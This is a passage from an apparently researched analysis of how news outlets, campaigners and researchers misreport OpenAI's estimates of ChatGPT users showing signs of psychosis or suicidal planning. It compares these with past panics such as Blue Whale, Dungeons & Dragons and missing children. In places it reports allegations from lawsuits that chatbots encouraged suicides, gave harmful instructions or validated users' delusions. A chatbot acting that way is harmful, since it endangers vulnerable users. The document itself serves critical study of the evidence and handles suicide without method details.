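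OpenAI's figure of 0.07% of weekly users covers only signs of psychosis and mania, but BBC News' *ChatGPT shares data on how many users exhibit psychosis or suicidal thoughts* (2025) referred to signs of emergencies "including mania, psychosis or suicidal thoughts" and then reported that 0.07% showed "such signs". The full BBC article probably gave the suicide figure too, because Newser's *In a Week, 1.2M ChatGPT Users Show Suicidal Intent* (2025) credits the BBC and reports the two percentages separately.

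Others kept the merged version. Arise News' *OpenAI Reveals 0.07% of ChatGPT Users Show Signs Of Psychosis Or Suicidal Thoughts* put it in the headline, and nss magazine's *ChatGPT is not good for mental health* credited it to an OpenAI report "published by the BBC". Anyone who read only one of these sentences would wrongly think that fewer than 560,000 users a week were suicidal, which is less than half of OpenAI's estimate.

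Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025) gives the merged figure of 0.07% and, three paragraphs later, 0.15% for users with signs of suicidal planning. These cannot both be right, because the first group includes everyone with suicidal thoughts and so cannot be smaller than the group planning suicide. The article also dates the Raines' lawsuit to April, the month their son died, instead of August.

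GMX's *More than half a million ChatGPT users show psychosis signs* combined the merged group of 560,000 with "an additional 1.2 million users" who showed signs of suicidal planning. As worded, both groups include suicidal users, but "additional" implies that the groups don't overlap.

#### Planning suicide and talking about it

Some headlines loosened the definition. The TechCrunch article *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* correctly quotes OpenAI's "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent" in its text, but its headline describes something milder than what OpenAI tried to measure. People can talk about suicide without planning it, so the number who raise the subject is probably higher than 1.2 million.

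Ars Technica's *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* credited TechCrunch for the calculation. Both articles therefore relied on the same estimate and the same multiplication, though someone who saw the figure in both might feel surer of it.

A different mistake is to multiply a percentage of messages by a number of users. OpenAI reported that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Multiplying that by 800 million users gives 400,000, which is a count of neither users nor messages.

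#### From "possible signs" to "AI psychosis"

OpenAI estimated how many users showed possible signs of illness, whatever its origin. Wired wrote that 560,000 people might be sending messages that "indicate they are experiencing mania or psychosis". Landymore's article changed this to conversations that may indicate "AI psychosis", a term OpenAI did not use in its post. The article's picture caption referred to such episodes "being caused by ChatGPT", which turned OpenAI's estimate into a measure of illness that the chatbot causes.

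Later articles dropped more of the caution. Futurism's *Doctors Say AI Use Is Almost Certainly Linked to Developing Psychosis* (2025) reported that OpenAI had estimated that "around half a million users" a week have conversations showing signs of AI psychosis. Landymore wrote in *Sam Altman Lets Loose About AI Psychosis* that OpenAI "has acknowledged" that about 500,000 users have conversations showing signs of psychosis. The second wording is better in that it doesn't attribute the psychosis to AI. But it omits "possible" and "mania", and "acknowledged" makes a tentative estimate that OpenAI chose to publish look like an admission of fact. The rounding, however, makes the number about 11% too low.

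The Guardian's *More than a million people every week show suicidal intent when chatting…* quoted OpenAI accurately, but its subheading described the finding as a statement about "how AI can exacerbate mental health issues", an effect OpenAI had not measured.

### Altman's 1,500

Altman roughly estimated that 1,500 ChatGPT users die by suicide each week. Madhyamam's *OpenAI considers alerting authorities over suicidal users* reported the figure as "up to 1,500 users a week" who might be talking to ChatGPT about suicide. The article's next paragraph gives his reasoning, so a careful reader could spot the difference.

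ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned* described Altman's figure of 1,500 people a week in three ways. The summary at the top says they "may be at risk". The text first describes them as people who may talk to ChatGPT about suicide and then die, which is close to what Altman guessed. Further down, it describes them only as ChatGPT's share of the world's suicides, which is all his arithmetic could show.

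Deaths and conversations differ greatly in number. Less than seven weeks after the interview, OpenAI's percentage implied that 1.2 million users a week showed signs of suicidal planning, 800 times Altman's number. Someone who read only Madhyamam's first description could have concluded that suicidal conversations had increased enormously that autumn. "Up to" and "as many as" are also misleading, because 1,500 was not a maximum.

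### Three scholarly citations

Researchers have started to cite OpenAI's estimates too. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung and colleagues multiplied the percentages correctly and added a caution about diagnosis that many news reports lacked.

The German clinic study by Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026), *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, cites OpenAI more loosely. Its introduction attributes to OpenAI the statement that "over a million users of ChatGPT show signs of severe mental distress". OpenAI had no category with that name. Diel and colleagues probably meant the 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning, but a reader could take the figure as a total for every kind of distress. The sentence also omits that the estimate was for a single week and that the signs were only potential.

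The missing details do little harm in the paper by Diel and colleagues, because they cite the number only to show that vulnerable people use chatbots, and a much smaller number would have shown the same. The details will matter if another researcher takes the sentence from that paper and uses it as a prevalence estimate. For this reason Baethge and Jergas advise authors to read and cite the original. In many of the studies they reviewed, citing an intermediate source counted as an error in itself.

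In the Vanderbilt records study, Bergson and colleagues repeated OpenAI's 0.07% correctly but treated it as support for their own, very different percentage, a problem that checking the number alone would not reveal.

### How typical these changes are

The table lists the main changes to OpenAI's and Altman's figures.

| Later wording | What changed | Effect on meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 million suicidal or putting ChatGPT first (Wired, first version) | Added two overlapping groups | Presents the highest possible total as the estimate |
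| 2.4 million confiding suicidal thoughts (Landymore) | Dropped the attachment group but kept its number | Doubles the suicide estimate |
| OpenAI "warned" of 2.4 million (South First) | Credited Wired's sum to OpenAI | Makes a reporter's calculation look like company data |
| 0.07% with psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts (BBC News, Health Tech World) | Added suicidal thoughts to another category | Makes suicidal users look less than half as numerous |
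| Over a million talk about suicide (TechCrunch headline) | Replaced signs of planning with any discussion | Describes something milder, for which the number is probably too low |
| Half a million with signs of "AI psychosis" (Futurism) | Replaced "psychosis or mania" | Suggests that AI is responsible |
| Up to 1,500 users talking about suicide (Madhyamam) | Replaced deaths with conversations | Makes such conversations look extremely rare |
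| Over a million in "severe mental distress" (Diel and colleagues) | Replaced OpenAI's category and left out the week | Leaves unclear who was counted and when |

Wired's sum and Landymore's retelling made the number of suicidal users look larger, while the BBC's merged category and Madhyamam's description made it look smaller. Carelessness explains changes in both directions better than a consistent wish to alarm people does, although the caption about episodes "being caused by ChatGPT" does fit the tone of Futurism's other coverage.

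Many retellings were accurate. The engineering institution IET kept the psychosis and suicide percentages separate and repeated OpenAI's definitions almost word for word. The Australian Psychological Society kept the phrase "possible signs" when it converted the 0.07% into 560,000 people. In August 2026 NPR quoted the definition of the 0.15% exactly and multiplied the percentage by 900 million users to get 1.35 million. It made clear that the result depended on the user count, though the percentage dated from the previous autumn, when there were fewer users.

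Hand-picked examples like these show how errors arise but not how often. Baethge and Jergas excluded studies of citations to a single paper from their main analysis because researchers may choose a paper they already know people misquote. In 2015 they had listed three such studies separately, in which researchers found problems in 14 of 121 references to one paper (12%), 76 of 150 to another (51%) and 19 of 32 to a third (59%). None of these percentages is a safe estimate of how often references to OpenAI's post have problems.

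To measure the error rate, researchers would need to take a random sample of all the articles that mention OpenAI's estimates and have two people independently compare each article with the post. If a fifth of the articles contained an error, a sample of 200 would usually give an estimate within about six percentage points of the true rate. The researchers would also have to decide whether a faulty agency story carried by ten websites counts as one error, because one writer made it, or as ten, because readers can find it in ten places.

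## How news organisations report and correct the figures

Most news coverage of chatbot harm is about particular people, not OpenAI's percentages. Someone who reads a dozen such stories will form an impression of how common and how well established the harm is, even if no story gives a number. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) examines 71 articles about 36 cases and records what each article reported and on what evidence.

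### Seventy-one articles about 36 cases

The Montreal researchers ran six searches on Google News and screened the first 100 results of each. Their main search combined words for chatbots with words such as "psychosis", "suicide" and "hospitalization". An article qualified if it came from a recognised news outlet, was in English or French, and described a specific case in which someone's mental health had worsened around the time they used a chatbot. Two people coded every article and settled disagreements by discussion. The researchers did not check the articles against medical or court records, because they were studying the coverage, not the cases.

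The searches allowed articles from November 2022 onward, but all 71 in the sample were published between 16 September 2025 and 19 January 2026, perhaps because Google News tends to put recent stories first. The sample therefore misses the first reports of the Belgian man's death in 2023 and of the Raines' lawsuit in August 2025. It covers the weeks when families filed seven suits on one day and Character.AI agreed to settle several others.

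The search terms also named only two products, ChatGPT and Character.AI, which account for 61 of the 71 articles. ChatGPT would probably have appeared in the most articles anyway, because it has so many users.

| What the coders recorded | Articles |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT was the chatbot involved | 51 of 71 |
| Headline had an alarmist tone | 29 of 71 |
| Article included a helpline or other crisis resource | 18 of 71 |
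| Article explicitly reported earlier mental illness | 12 of 71 |
| Article acknowledged an alternative explanation | 4 of 71 |
| Outcome was a suicide | 35 of 61 |
| Outcome was a psychiatric hospitalisation | 12 of 61 |
| Evidence was mainly chat logs or screenshots | 34 of 61 |
| Evidence was a police or medical document | 1 of 61 |

The lower rows have a smaller denominator because the coders made no entry for ten articles. Missing entries affect the lawsuit figure most. The paper reports that 93% of articles mentioned a lawsuit, which is 42 of the 45 articles with an entry. If the 26 articles left blank mentioned no lawsuit, the share is 59%.

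The abstract describes the 35 suicides as "cases", but 35 is the number of articles. Those articles could cover ten suicides reported three or four times each, or 30 suicides reported once or twice. In their discussion, Chung and colleagues mention "at least 3 cases" of suicide or attempted suicide in which relatives or clinicians believed that a chatbot had contributed. They published their dataset and gave each case an identifier, so another researcher could recount the outcomes by person.

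The figures on age have the same weakness. Of 21 articles about minors, 19 reported a death, compared with 17 of 35 about adults. These figures do not show that chatbots are more dangerous for teenagers, because a single widely covered death could account for several of the 19, and reporters may be reluctant to write about a living child who has had a breakdown.

Chung and colleagues warn that the press favours tragic incidents and those that reach court, so less dramatic experiences are under-represented. Suicide was the outcome in 57% of the articles with an entry, but in only about 2% of the 185 Human Line Project reports that researchers at King's College London analysed. Those reports came from people who volunteered stories of harm, so even they probably include a larger share of severe cases than a random sample of troubled users would.

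### How the articles described the cause

Chung and colleagues found that articles used fairly cautious causal language, although they had expected many to use language stronger than their evidence. Of 61 articles, 33 mainly used "alleged", 14 used "contributed to" and five used "caused".

"Alleged" means only that somebody else made the claim. A reporter can attribute every sentence to a lawsuit and still give readers only one explanation for a death. Only four articles acknowledged an alternative explanation. Many mentioned stressful events in the person's life, so the coders seem to have counted a problem as an alternative explanation only when the article offered it as a possible cause.

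More than half of the articles gave no information about the person's earlier mental health, but that is poor evidence that the person had been well. Among people who described their own experience to the Human Line Project, 55% reported an earlier diagnosis.

Of the 61 articles, 34 relied mainly on chat logs, the best evidence, but only one of the five that used "caused" did. Two of the five relied on relatives' testimony, and the coders put the evidence in the other two under "other" or "unknown". Five articles are too few to establish a pattern, but the strongest claims evidently did not come mainly from reporters who had seen the conversations.

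A chat log is better evidence of what the chatbot wrote than a relative's memory, but it matters who chose the extracts. Of the 71 articles, 34 relied on chat logs and 42 mentioned a lawsuit, so at least five did both, and the real overlap is probably much larger. In those cases, the reporter may have seen only the passages that a plaintiff's lawyer had put in the complaint.

### What each source has to gain

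Lawsuits are convenient for reporters because, as Chung and colleagues point out, they supply a structured story, identifiable people and documents to quote. American law also generally protects reporters who accurately describe a court filing, even if its allegations turn out to be false. Plaintiffs' lawyers gain from the coverage, which can bring them new clients and pressure a company to settle. This helps to explain why cases with a lawsuit dominate the news, though it doesn't mean the allegations are untrue.

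Companies have reasons to say little about a death while a suit is pending. Of the 60 articles with an entry for the company's response, 27 reported that it had announced safety updates, 17 that it had not commented, and only four a denial or dispute. A company can announce new parental controls without discussing the person who died, whereas arguing in public that a teenager was already ill can look callous. Reporters then have no competing account to quote, which may be one reason so few articles offered another explanation.

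Campaign groups want new laws, and some of their language comes from the courts. Public Citizen's *Counterfeit Companionship* (2026) argues that emotional relationships with AI companions "may be" unsatisfying in ways that raise the risk of mental health crises and suicide. It then calls the products "unsafe and defective", without the "may". A plaintiff in a product liability case has to prove that the product was defective.

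A support group such as the Human Line Project depends on publicity to reach people who need it. News coverage brings in more members, whose cases raise the group's total, and a higher total gives journalists a reason to cover the group again.

Reporters and editors compete for readers, and a death makes a stronger story than a bad month that someone recovered from. They are also short of time, so they rely on whatever a lawyer or press office has already written.

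### Exaggeration in press releases

Reporters covering research often start from a university's press release. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) examined 462 releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. It compared each with the journal article behind it and with any resulting news stories, 668 in total.

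They graded the main claim on a seven-level scale when the research had found only a correlation. "Drinking wine is linked to cancer risk" ranks below "drinking wine might increase cancer risk", which ranks below "drinking wine increases cancer risk". They counted a release or news story as exaggerated if its claim was stronger than the journal article's.

A third of the releases exaggerated the causal claim. When the release exaggerated, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. Applying those rates to the 261 stories in this part of the study suggests that about seven in ten exaggerated stories followed an exaggerated release.

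That doesn't prove that the releases were responsible. A surprising result might tempt a press officer and a reporter to exaggerate independently, or a scientist might exaggerate to both. But the finding does count against the common assumption that journalists add most of the hype. Exaggeration seemed to bring the universities little extra coverage. Releases with exaggerated causal claims led to at least one news story 57% of the time, against 50% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

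Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study with releases from 2014 and 2015. They did not replicate the original finding that exaggerated health advice in a release tended to reappear in the news, but the finding for causal claims has held up in several samples.

#### Trying to make releases clearer

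*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) tested whether better press releases lead to better news. Nine British press offices sent the researchers 312 releases before publication, and the researchers randomly chose which to edit. In some, they matched the headline and main claim to the evidence, using "may" or "linked" for correlations. In others, they added a sentence about whether the study could establish cause, and some releases got both changes. The press offices could reject the suggested edits.

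News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the researchers had set out to correct the press release's claims and 52% of the time otherwise, a small but statistically significant difference. For the main claims in the stories, the figures were 62% and 60%, a difference that could be due to chance. The cautious releases attracted as much coverage as the others.

The trial was unlikely to find a large effect because few releases changed. Of the 144 whose claims the researchers tried to match to the evidence, 55 already matched it, 30 made no causal claim, and press offices accepted a correction to only 35. Adams and colleagues also compared releases by their final wording, regardless of who wrote it. Headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time after a well-matched release and 32% after a poorly matched one. This comparison was not randomised, so the difference may arise simply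 because careful press offices deal with careful journalists.

Some evidence suggests that press offices can also change without an experiment. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, found unjustified causal claims in 28% of press releases from early 2014 and 13% from early 2015, just after the 2014 study appeared. The rate in 2011 had been 19%, so 2014 may have been an unusually bad year. The rate in news stories fell from 30% to 20%, but the fall was not statistically significant.

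The smaller change in the news is what simple arithmetic predicts. Suppose that 70% of stories overstate the cause when the release does, and 15% do so when it does not. If *p* is the share of releases with an overstatement, the share of stories with one is

*n* = 0.7*p* + 0.15(1 − *p*)

If the share of press releases that overstate the cause fell from 28% to 13%, the share of news stories that do so would fall only from about 30% to 22%. Even if every release were accurate, 15% of stories would still overstate the cause.

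Causal claims about chatbots have come from both news outlets and university news offices. Futurism's headline about the Danish records study made a causal claim, even though Aarhus University's release had warned against one. Northeastern University's news office reported one of the university's own researchers as saying that prolonged interaction with chatbots "can lead" people to become emotionally dependent on them. Adams and colleagues would class that as a strong claim, suitable for experimental evidence.

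*Discordance in causal terminology between scientific papers and subsequent press releases* shows how to check press releases about chatbots more systematically. The researchers compared 61 releases about chronic traumatic encephalopathy, a brain disease associated with repeated blows to the head, with the abstracts of the papers behind them. They gave associative terms 0 points, conditional terms 1 and deterministic terms 2. A similar comparison for chatbots would take a small team a few weeks, but it would miss any caveats that appear only in the body of a paper.

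#### Causal claims in the journal articles

Sometimes the overstatement is already in the research. Bratton and colleagues estimated in 2020 that 40% of 168 journal articles based on correlations made causal claims.

The review of 71 news articles has the same problem. Chung and colleagues state that media reports cannot establish cause, but they conclude in their discussion that chatbots "can become catalysts for psychiatric decompensation" in high-risk people. They also write that severe outcomes "appear rare", although they say elsewhere that they have no denominator. A reporter could quote either sentence accurately and still mislead readers about what the study measured.

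Abesadze and colleagues have already reused the review as one of the 35 numbered "cases" in their Cureus paper, where they describe the chatbots as having "validated maladaptive beliefs" and reinforced distorted thinking. The table row labels the cases "media-reported" but states the chatbots' role as fact. An allegation in a lawsuit can therefore be repeated in a news story, then in a review of news stories, and then in a medical journal as a description of how chatbots harm patients, without anyone having checked it.

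### A Futurism headline from October 2026

In a headline on 2 October 2026, Futurism credited "New Research" with the claim that chatbots are apparently causing psychological harm, while in the subheading it wrote that "researchers argue" a link exists. Researchers at Northeastern University London and King's College London published the paper in JMIR Mental Health, and Harrison Dupré explains in the article that it draws on existing research.

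"New research finds" would lead most readers to expect new data, such as results from following a group of users over time. A paper that brings together earlier studies can be valuable, but it cannot provide stronger evidence about cause than those studies contain. The headline also leaves out the possible benefits that the article mentions, including short-term reductions in loneliness.

Other reviews from 2026 were more cautious about cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found "no clear evidence that chatbot usage causes any particular mental health issue" and noted that systematic studies were lacking, but the same passage cites research suggesting that chatbots might amplify delusions in people who are already vulnerable. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* covers studies in which people described distress after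 losing a chatbot or becoming attached to one. It concludes that such accounts help to explain the experience but do not show how common it is or that AI caused the harm.

One of the outcomes in the Futurism article is "addiction-like attachment". Two months later, Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reported on a review of 12 studies that found people can form meaningful bonds with chatbots, but that the evidence falls short of showing a distinct behavioural addiction. The two descriptions are compatible, since something can resemble an addiction without being one, but a reader who saw only the first would probably assume researchers had settled the question.

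### Why so few errors lead to corrections

Newspapers correct only a small fraction of their mistakes. Scott Maier, a journalism researcher at the University of Oregon, asked people who had been sources for stories in ten American daily newspapers to check those stories. In results published in 2007, they identified factual errors in 1,220 stories, of which the newspapers had corrected 23, just under 2%. Some of the supposed errors may have been matters of dispute, but even if half of those stories contained no real error, the newspapers would have corrected fewer than 4% of the rest. The study predates today's online news, where an editor can change a story within minutes.

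Editors usually learn of mistakes from complaints. A mother will notice if a newspaper gets her son's age wrong, but an article that confuses 560,000 users who may have psychosis with 1.2 million who may be suicidal misdescribes nobody in particular. OpenAI could complain, but it has little reason to draw attention to either number, especially when the mistake makes the problem look smaller.

A correction changes only the article that contains it. Wired published a combined total of 2.4 million users and separated the two groups the next day, but this did not correct articles that had already used the combined total. People can also introduce new mistakes when they recalculate a figure. The International AI Safety Report converted OpenAI's 0.07% into about 490,000 people, but Briefly's *The Emotional Implications of the AI Risk Report 2026* pairs that number with a different percentage and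 applies it to emotional dependency.

Fact-checkers, like anyone else, can compare a published percentage with OpenAI's post, or a quotation with the chat log if the family has released it. No document shows whether a chatbot caused a death, so on that question fact-checkers can only report who has made the claim and whether a court or coroner has ruled on it.

### Guidelines on reporting suicide

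The World Health Organization's guidelines for journalists advise against presenting a suicide as the result of a single cause. They also advise against describing the method, and recommend telling readers where to get help. One reason is that prominent coverage of a suicide can lead to others, particularly among people who identify with the person who died. A story that attributes a suicide to one event can make suicide seem like a natural response to that event.

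The articles that Chung and colleagues studied often did not follow this advice. About three quarters did not include a crisis resource, and almost none acknowledged an alternative explanation. When a chat log contains dangerous information from the chatbot, quoting it shows how serious the failure was but also gives readers that information. A reporter can avoid this by saying that the chatbot gave instructions but leaving out what they were.

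A serious objection to the advice against naming a single cause is that it can lead reporters to leave out a product's role. If a reporter writes only that suicide is complex and that the person had been depressed, readers may never learn that a chatbot encouraged the suicide. That omission benefits the company and deprives other families of a warning. Reporters can describe the chatbot's role alongside the depression, just as they would report a car's faulty brakes even if the driver was also tired.

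The guidelines do not require such silence, however. They advise against reducing a death to one cause, and a reporter can follow them while describing in detail what a chatbot wrote. The coroner in Molly Russell's case named both her depression and the online content she had seen. When parents blame ChatGPT's replies for a boy's death, a news story can likewise add, in a sentence or two, that he had suicidal thoughts before he used it and that no court has yet decided the case.

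The headline is a harder choice because it has room for only one or two of these facts. Adams and colleagues note that someone other than the reporter normally writes it. "Parents sue OpenAI over son's suicide" is accurate whatever a jury decides, while "ChatGPT drove boy to suicide" depends on the parents being right and even then leaves out everything else that contributed.

### AI assistants as news sources

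Some people now get their news by asking a chatbot, which adds another retelling between the original figure and the reader. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with 31% of answers having serious ones such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20% had major accuracy problems.

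Those tests covered news in general and used models that companies have since replaced, so 45% is not an estimate of how often today's assistants misreport figures about chatbot harm. Poor sourcing would be especially harmful for these figures. If an assistant attributes the 2.4 million total to OpenAI without linking to its post, the user has no reason to look for Wired's addition. With the link, the user can quickly see that the number is not in the post.

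## Earlier alarms that collapsed and one that was confirmed

Earlier alarms about dangers to children also started with a few cases and grew through the press. Campaigners and reporters blamed an online game for 130 suicides in Russia, linked 125 deaths to Dungeons & Dragons, and claimed that strangers kidnapped 50,000 American children a year. None of these claims held up. In 1999, however, 15 reports of babies falling ill after a new vaccine led researchers to confirm the danger within months.

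### The "Blue Whale" game

On 16 May 2016 the Russian newspaper Novaya Gazeta published an article by Galina Mursalieva about groups on VKontakte, Russia's largest social network, where teenagers shared pictures of whales and posts about suicide. Mursalieva suggested that "curators" in some groups ran a game that set players 50 tasks over 50 days, the last of which was suicide. The fact-checking site Snopes translates a passage in which the newspaper counted 130 child suicides in Russia between November 2015 and April 2016 and said that almost all the children had belonged to the same online group. The article tied "at least" 80 of the deaths to the game, but the figure of 130 became famous.

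That number seems to have come from Sergey Pestov, whose daughter had died around Christmas 2015. The journalist Evgeny Berg traced it to him, according to *Blue Whale*, a BBC investigation (Adeane, 2019). Pestov had searched news reports and other public sources for deaths he thought were connected with the groups. He and his wife also produced a brochure implying that foreign intelligence agents were inciting Russian children to suicide.

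Mursalieva rejects this explanation. She told Adeane that the figure of 130 was based on the conclusions of more than 200 parents who had lost children, and that she had checked many things herself. If she is right, the number had more sources than Berg thought, but all of them started with a death and then looked back at the child's online account. Nobody had counted the living teenagers in the same groups, so nobody could tell whether members died more often than other unhappy teenagers.

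Global Voices' *Russian Media and Internet Users Debate the Ethics of Reporting* (2016) describes how some readers criticised the article's ethics, methods and conclusions within days. The story spread anyway, and the article drew more than 1.5 million views. A regional governor compared the game to the Islamic State group. Russia's children's rights commissioner announced a 57% rise in child suicides in 2016 and named "group death" games as a main reason. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How A Teenager's Suicide Sparked Panic* quotes a Russian academic who replied that the source of the 57% was unclear, because the government had not yet released that year's figures. The academic also said that teenage suicide rates had fallen over the previous five years.

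Abroad, IBTimes UK's *'Blue Whale death cult' social media craze* put "up to 130 suicides" in its headline, and people began to connect deaths in the United States and India with the game. Publicity had given relatives something new to look for, and one American family saw a meaning in their daughter's large paintings, which appeared to show blue whales, only after learning about the challenge.

Alexandra Arkhipova, a professor of folklore in Moscow, joined the groups with colleagues and found that the curators were children aged 12 to 14 who were copying what they had read or heard. Other children were waiting for a game that never started. Her research suggests that the game may not have existed in any substantial way before the article described it. This is good evidence about the groups she entered, but it cannot show who was writing in them in 2015.

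Police did arrest a 21-year-old, Philipp Budeikin, in November 2016. He faced 15 charges, and all but one had collapsed by the following month. In May 2017 he pleaded guilty to inciting teenagers to suicide and was sentenced to three years in prison. Budeikin boasted to a reporter that he had been "cleansing" society, while his friends told Berg that he had posted shocking material to attract followers and advertise his music. Both accounts could be true, but neither supports a count of 130. When Adeane wrote in January 2019, neither journalists nor police had proved that any suicide was linked to the groups.

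When questioned about that, Mursalieva said there had been far more than 130 cases and asked how anyone could confirm them. Her question is fair about a single death, but it applies equally to the number she published.

### Dungeons & Dragons

Irving Pulling, a high-school student in Virginia, died by suicide in June 1982. His mother, Patricia Pulling, blamed Dungeons & Dragons, a game in which players act out the adventures of invented characters. She believed a curse placed on his character during a game at school had driven him to suicide. She sued the school's principal, and a court dismissed the case in October 1983. She then campaigned through a group called Bothered About Dungeons & Dragons.

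An early press release from Pulling's group and the National Coalition on Television Violence called the game a major factor in at least nine suicides and murders. Scheele reproduces part of the release in *PRESS RELEASE FROM WASHINGTON*. The two groups wanted warnings on the game's books. According to The Escapist, a games magazine, one federal agency passed their petition to another, which eventually rejected it. By 1987 Pulling's count had reached 125 deaths.

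Much of what is known about her methods comes from Michael Stackpole, a role-playing game designer who had an interest in defending the games. In *The Pulling Report* (1990), he says she took most of her material from newspaper cuttings and kept reporting cases as game-related after parents or later articles had denied the connection. She reprinted only the first 14 of the Washington Post's 20 column inches about her son. The part she left out included a classmate's remark that he had problems unrelated to the game, although the part she kept mentioned that he had trouble fitting in.

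Pulling also made an arithmetic error when she estimated that 8% of people in the Richmond area were involved in Satanic worship. She had added 4% of teenagers to 4% of adults. A reporter pointed out that 4% of each group is 4% of the whole population. Pulling answered that 8% was probably "conservative" anyway.

#### Stackpole's sum

Stackpole (1989), in *Game Hysteria and the Truth*, compared the list with the number of suicides to expect if the game had no effect. He took Pulling's own figure of 4 million players. Between 1975 and 1980 the yearly suicide rate among Americans aged 15 to 24 ranged from 11.7 to 12.8 per 100,000, which gives

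4,000,000 × 11.7 / 100,000 = 468

4,000,000 × 12.8 / 100,000 = 512

About half of the 125 deaths on Pulling's list were murders, which leaves roughly 62 suicides over several years. About 500 suicides would be expected among players every year. That figure is probably too high, because many players were younger than 15 and suicide is much rarer at that age. But even a quarter of it, about 120 a year, would be twice the number of suicides on the list.

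The calculation is a good answer to anyone who thinks 62 suicides among players is suspiciously high. But Stackpole also wrote that the statistical evidence suggests "quite the opposite" of Pulling's claim, which doesn't follow. Pulling's list included only the deaths she had heard about. If about 500 players a year were dying by suicide, she had missed nearly all of them, and the low total reflects how she found cases. If the game had raised players' risk by 10%, it would have caused about 50 extra deaths a year, which neither the list nor the calculation would have revealed.

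Pulling insisted that many more cases had not been publicised. She was very likely right, but hundreds of players died each year for reasons unrelated to the game, so she could have added many more deaths to her list without showing that the game was dangerous.

Stackpole also cites the New York physician S. Kenneth Schonberg, who studied more than 700 adolescents who had attempted suicide and found no case that pointed to a role-playing game. This is better evidence than the sum because the study started from suicide attempts rather than from players. If none of 700 attempts involved such a game, the true share is probably below about 0.4%. That estimate holds only if the researchers would have learned of a game's role, and teenagers may not have mentioned it unless asked.

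No controlled study settled whether the game led to suicide. *Fantasy Game Turns into Deadly Reality*, a newspaper article from the period, acknowledged that no scientific study had linked the two and that the evidence was "largely anecdotal", although its headline implied a link.

### Fifty thousand kidnapped children

In *When good guys lie*, Hodges traces the claim about kidnapped children to John Walsh, whose six-year-old son Adam was kidnapped in 1981. Walsh told a congressional hearing that 50,000 children a year "are abducted by strangers for reasons of foul play". He later called the figure a "guesstimate" that he had made after talking to missing-children organisations. The figure had no data behind it, unlike the 1980 letter on opioid addiction, which contained data that later authors could misapply.

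Campaigners, reporters and members of Congress repeated the figure, and other figures appeared alongside it. The Los Angeles Times article *Hysteria Inflates Estimates of Missing Children* (1985) reports a senator's claim that some 4,000 abducted children a year were later found dead. By comparison, homicides of all kinds killed about 900 American children under 15 each year. A congressman claimed that 11,000 children in Colorado were listed as abducted and cited a county sheriff's department, but an investigator at the department said it had no such figures.

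Some of the inflated figures came from misreading the FBI's computer records. In March 1985 police entered 27,489 reports of missing juveniles, and 27,520 reports, some from earlier months, were removed. Some groups multiplied one month's entries by 12 and announced more than 300,000 missing children. Their total included children who had been gone only briefly, but they described it as though none had come home.

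#### The *Denver Post* investigation

Diana Griego, a 25-year-old reporter at the *Denver Post*, began to doubt the alarming numbers while writing about a dentist who put coded microdots in children's teeth so authorities could identify them. According to Time's *Old-Fashioned Pickax Journalism*, she telephoned the FBI and several private groups, and nobody could back the numbers up. The *Denver Post* published its investigation on 13 May 1985, which won a Pulitzer Prize the following year.

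Documented cases were far fewer. The FBI had 67 cases of children kidnapped by strangers in 1984, and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children had firm records of 142. Child Find, a group that had strongly supported the 50,000 figure, now put the yearly number below 600. About 95% of missing-children reports concerned runaways, most of whom returned within three days, and most of the rest were custody disputes.

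FBI spokesman Bill Carter suggested a simple check. More than 50,000 American soldiers died in Vietnam, he said, and almost everyone knew someone who had been killed there. He asked, "Do you know a child who has been abducted?" This was an informal version of the method Scott Alexander later applied to AI psychosis. It is too crude to distinguish 100 cases a year from 600, but it provides good evidence against a claim of 50,000.

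#### Three national surveys

In 1984, Congress passed a law requiring regular national studies of missing children. The researchers published estimates for several definitions. One was the "stereotypical kidnapping", in which a stranger or slight acquaintance takes a child and either keeps them overnight, moves them at least 50 miles, demands a ransom, intends to keep them permanently, or kills them.

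The first estimates come from *The abduction of children by strangers and nonfamily members* (1992), the second from *Nonfamily Abducted Children* (Finkelhor, Hammer and Sedlak, 2002), and the third from *Child Victims of Stereotypical Kidnappings Known to Law Enforcement in 2011* (Wolak, Finkelhor and Sedlak, 2016).

| What the researchers counted | Year | Estimated children |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical kidnappings | 1988 | 200–300 |
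| Stereotypical kidnappings | 1997 | 115 |
| Stereotypical kidnappings | 2011 | 105 |
| Abductions by anyone outside the family, as the law defines them | 1988 | 3,200–4,600 |
| Abductions by anyone outside the family, broadly defined | 1999 | 58,200 |
| Attempted abductions by anyone outside the family | 1988 | 114,600 |

Walsh's claim was about strangers and foul play, for which the closest estimate is 115, about one five-hundredth of the broad total of 58,200. A campaigner could still present the broad total as proof that Walsh's 50,000 was right, but it includes abductions by friends, neighbours and former boyfriends. In one example from Finkelhor and colleagues, a babysitter refused to let three children go home until their family paid her for earlier work. In another, a school bus driver took a four-year-old on a 20-mile joyride.

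Nearly half of the children in the broader category were sexually assaulted. Someone studying violence against children would need the estimate of 58,200, while a parent wondering how often strangers carry children off would need the 115. The broader estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 24,100 to 92,400.

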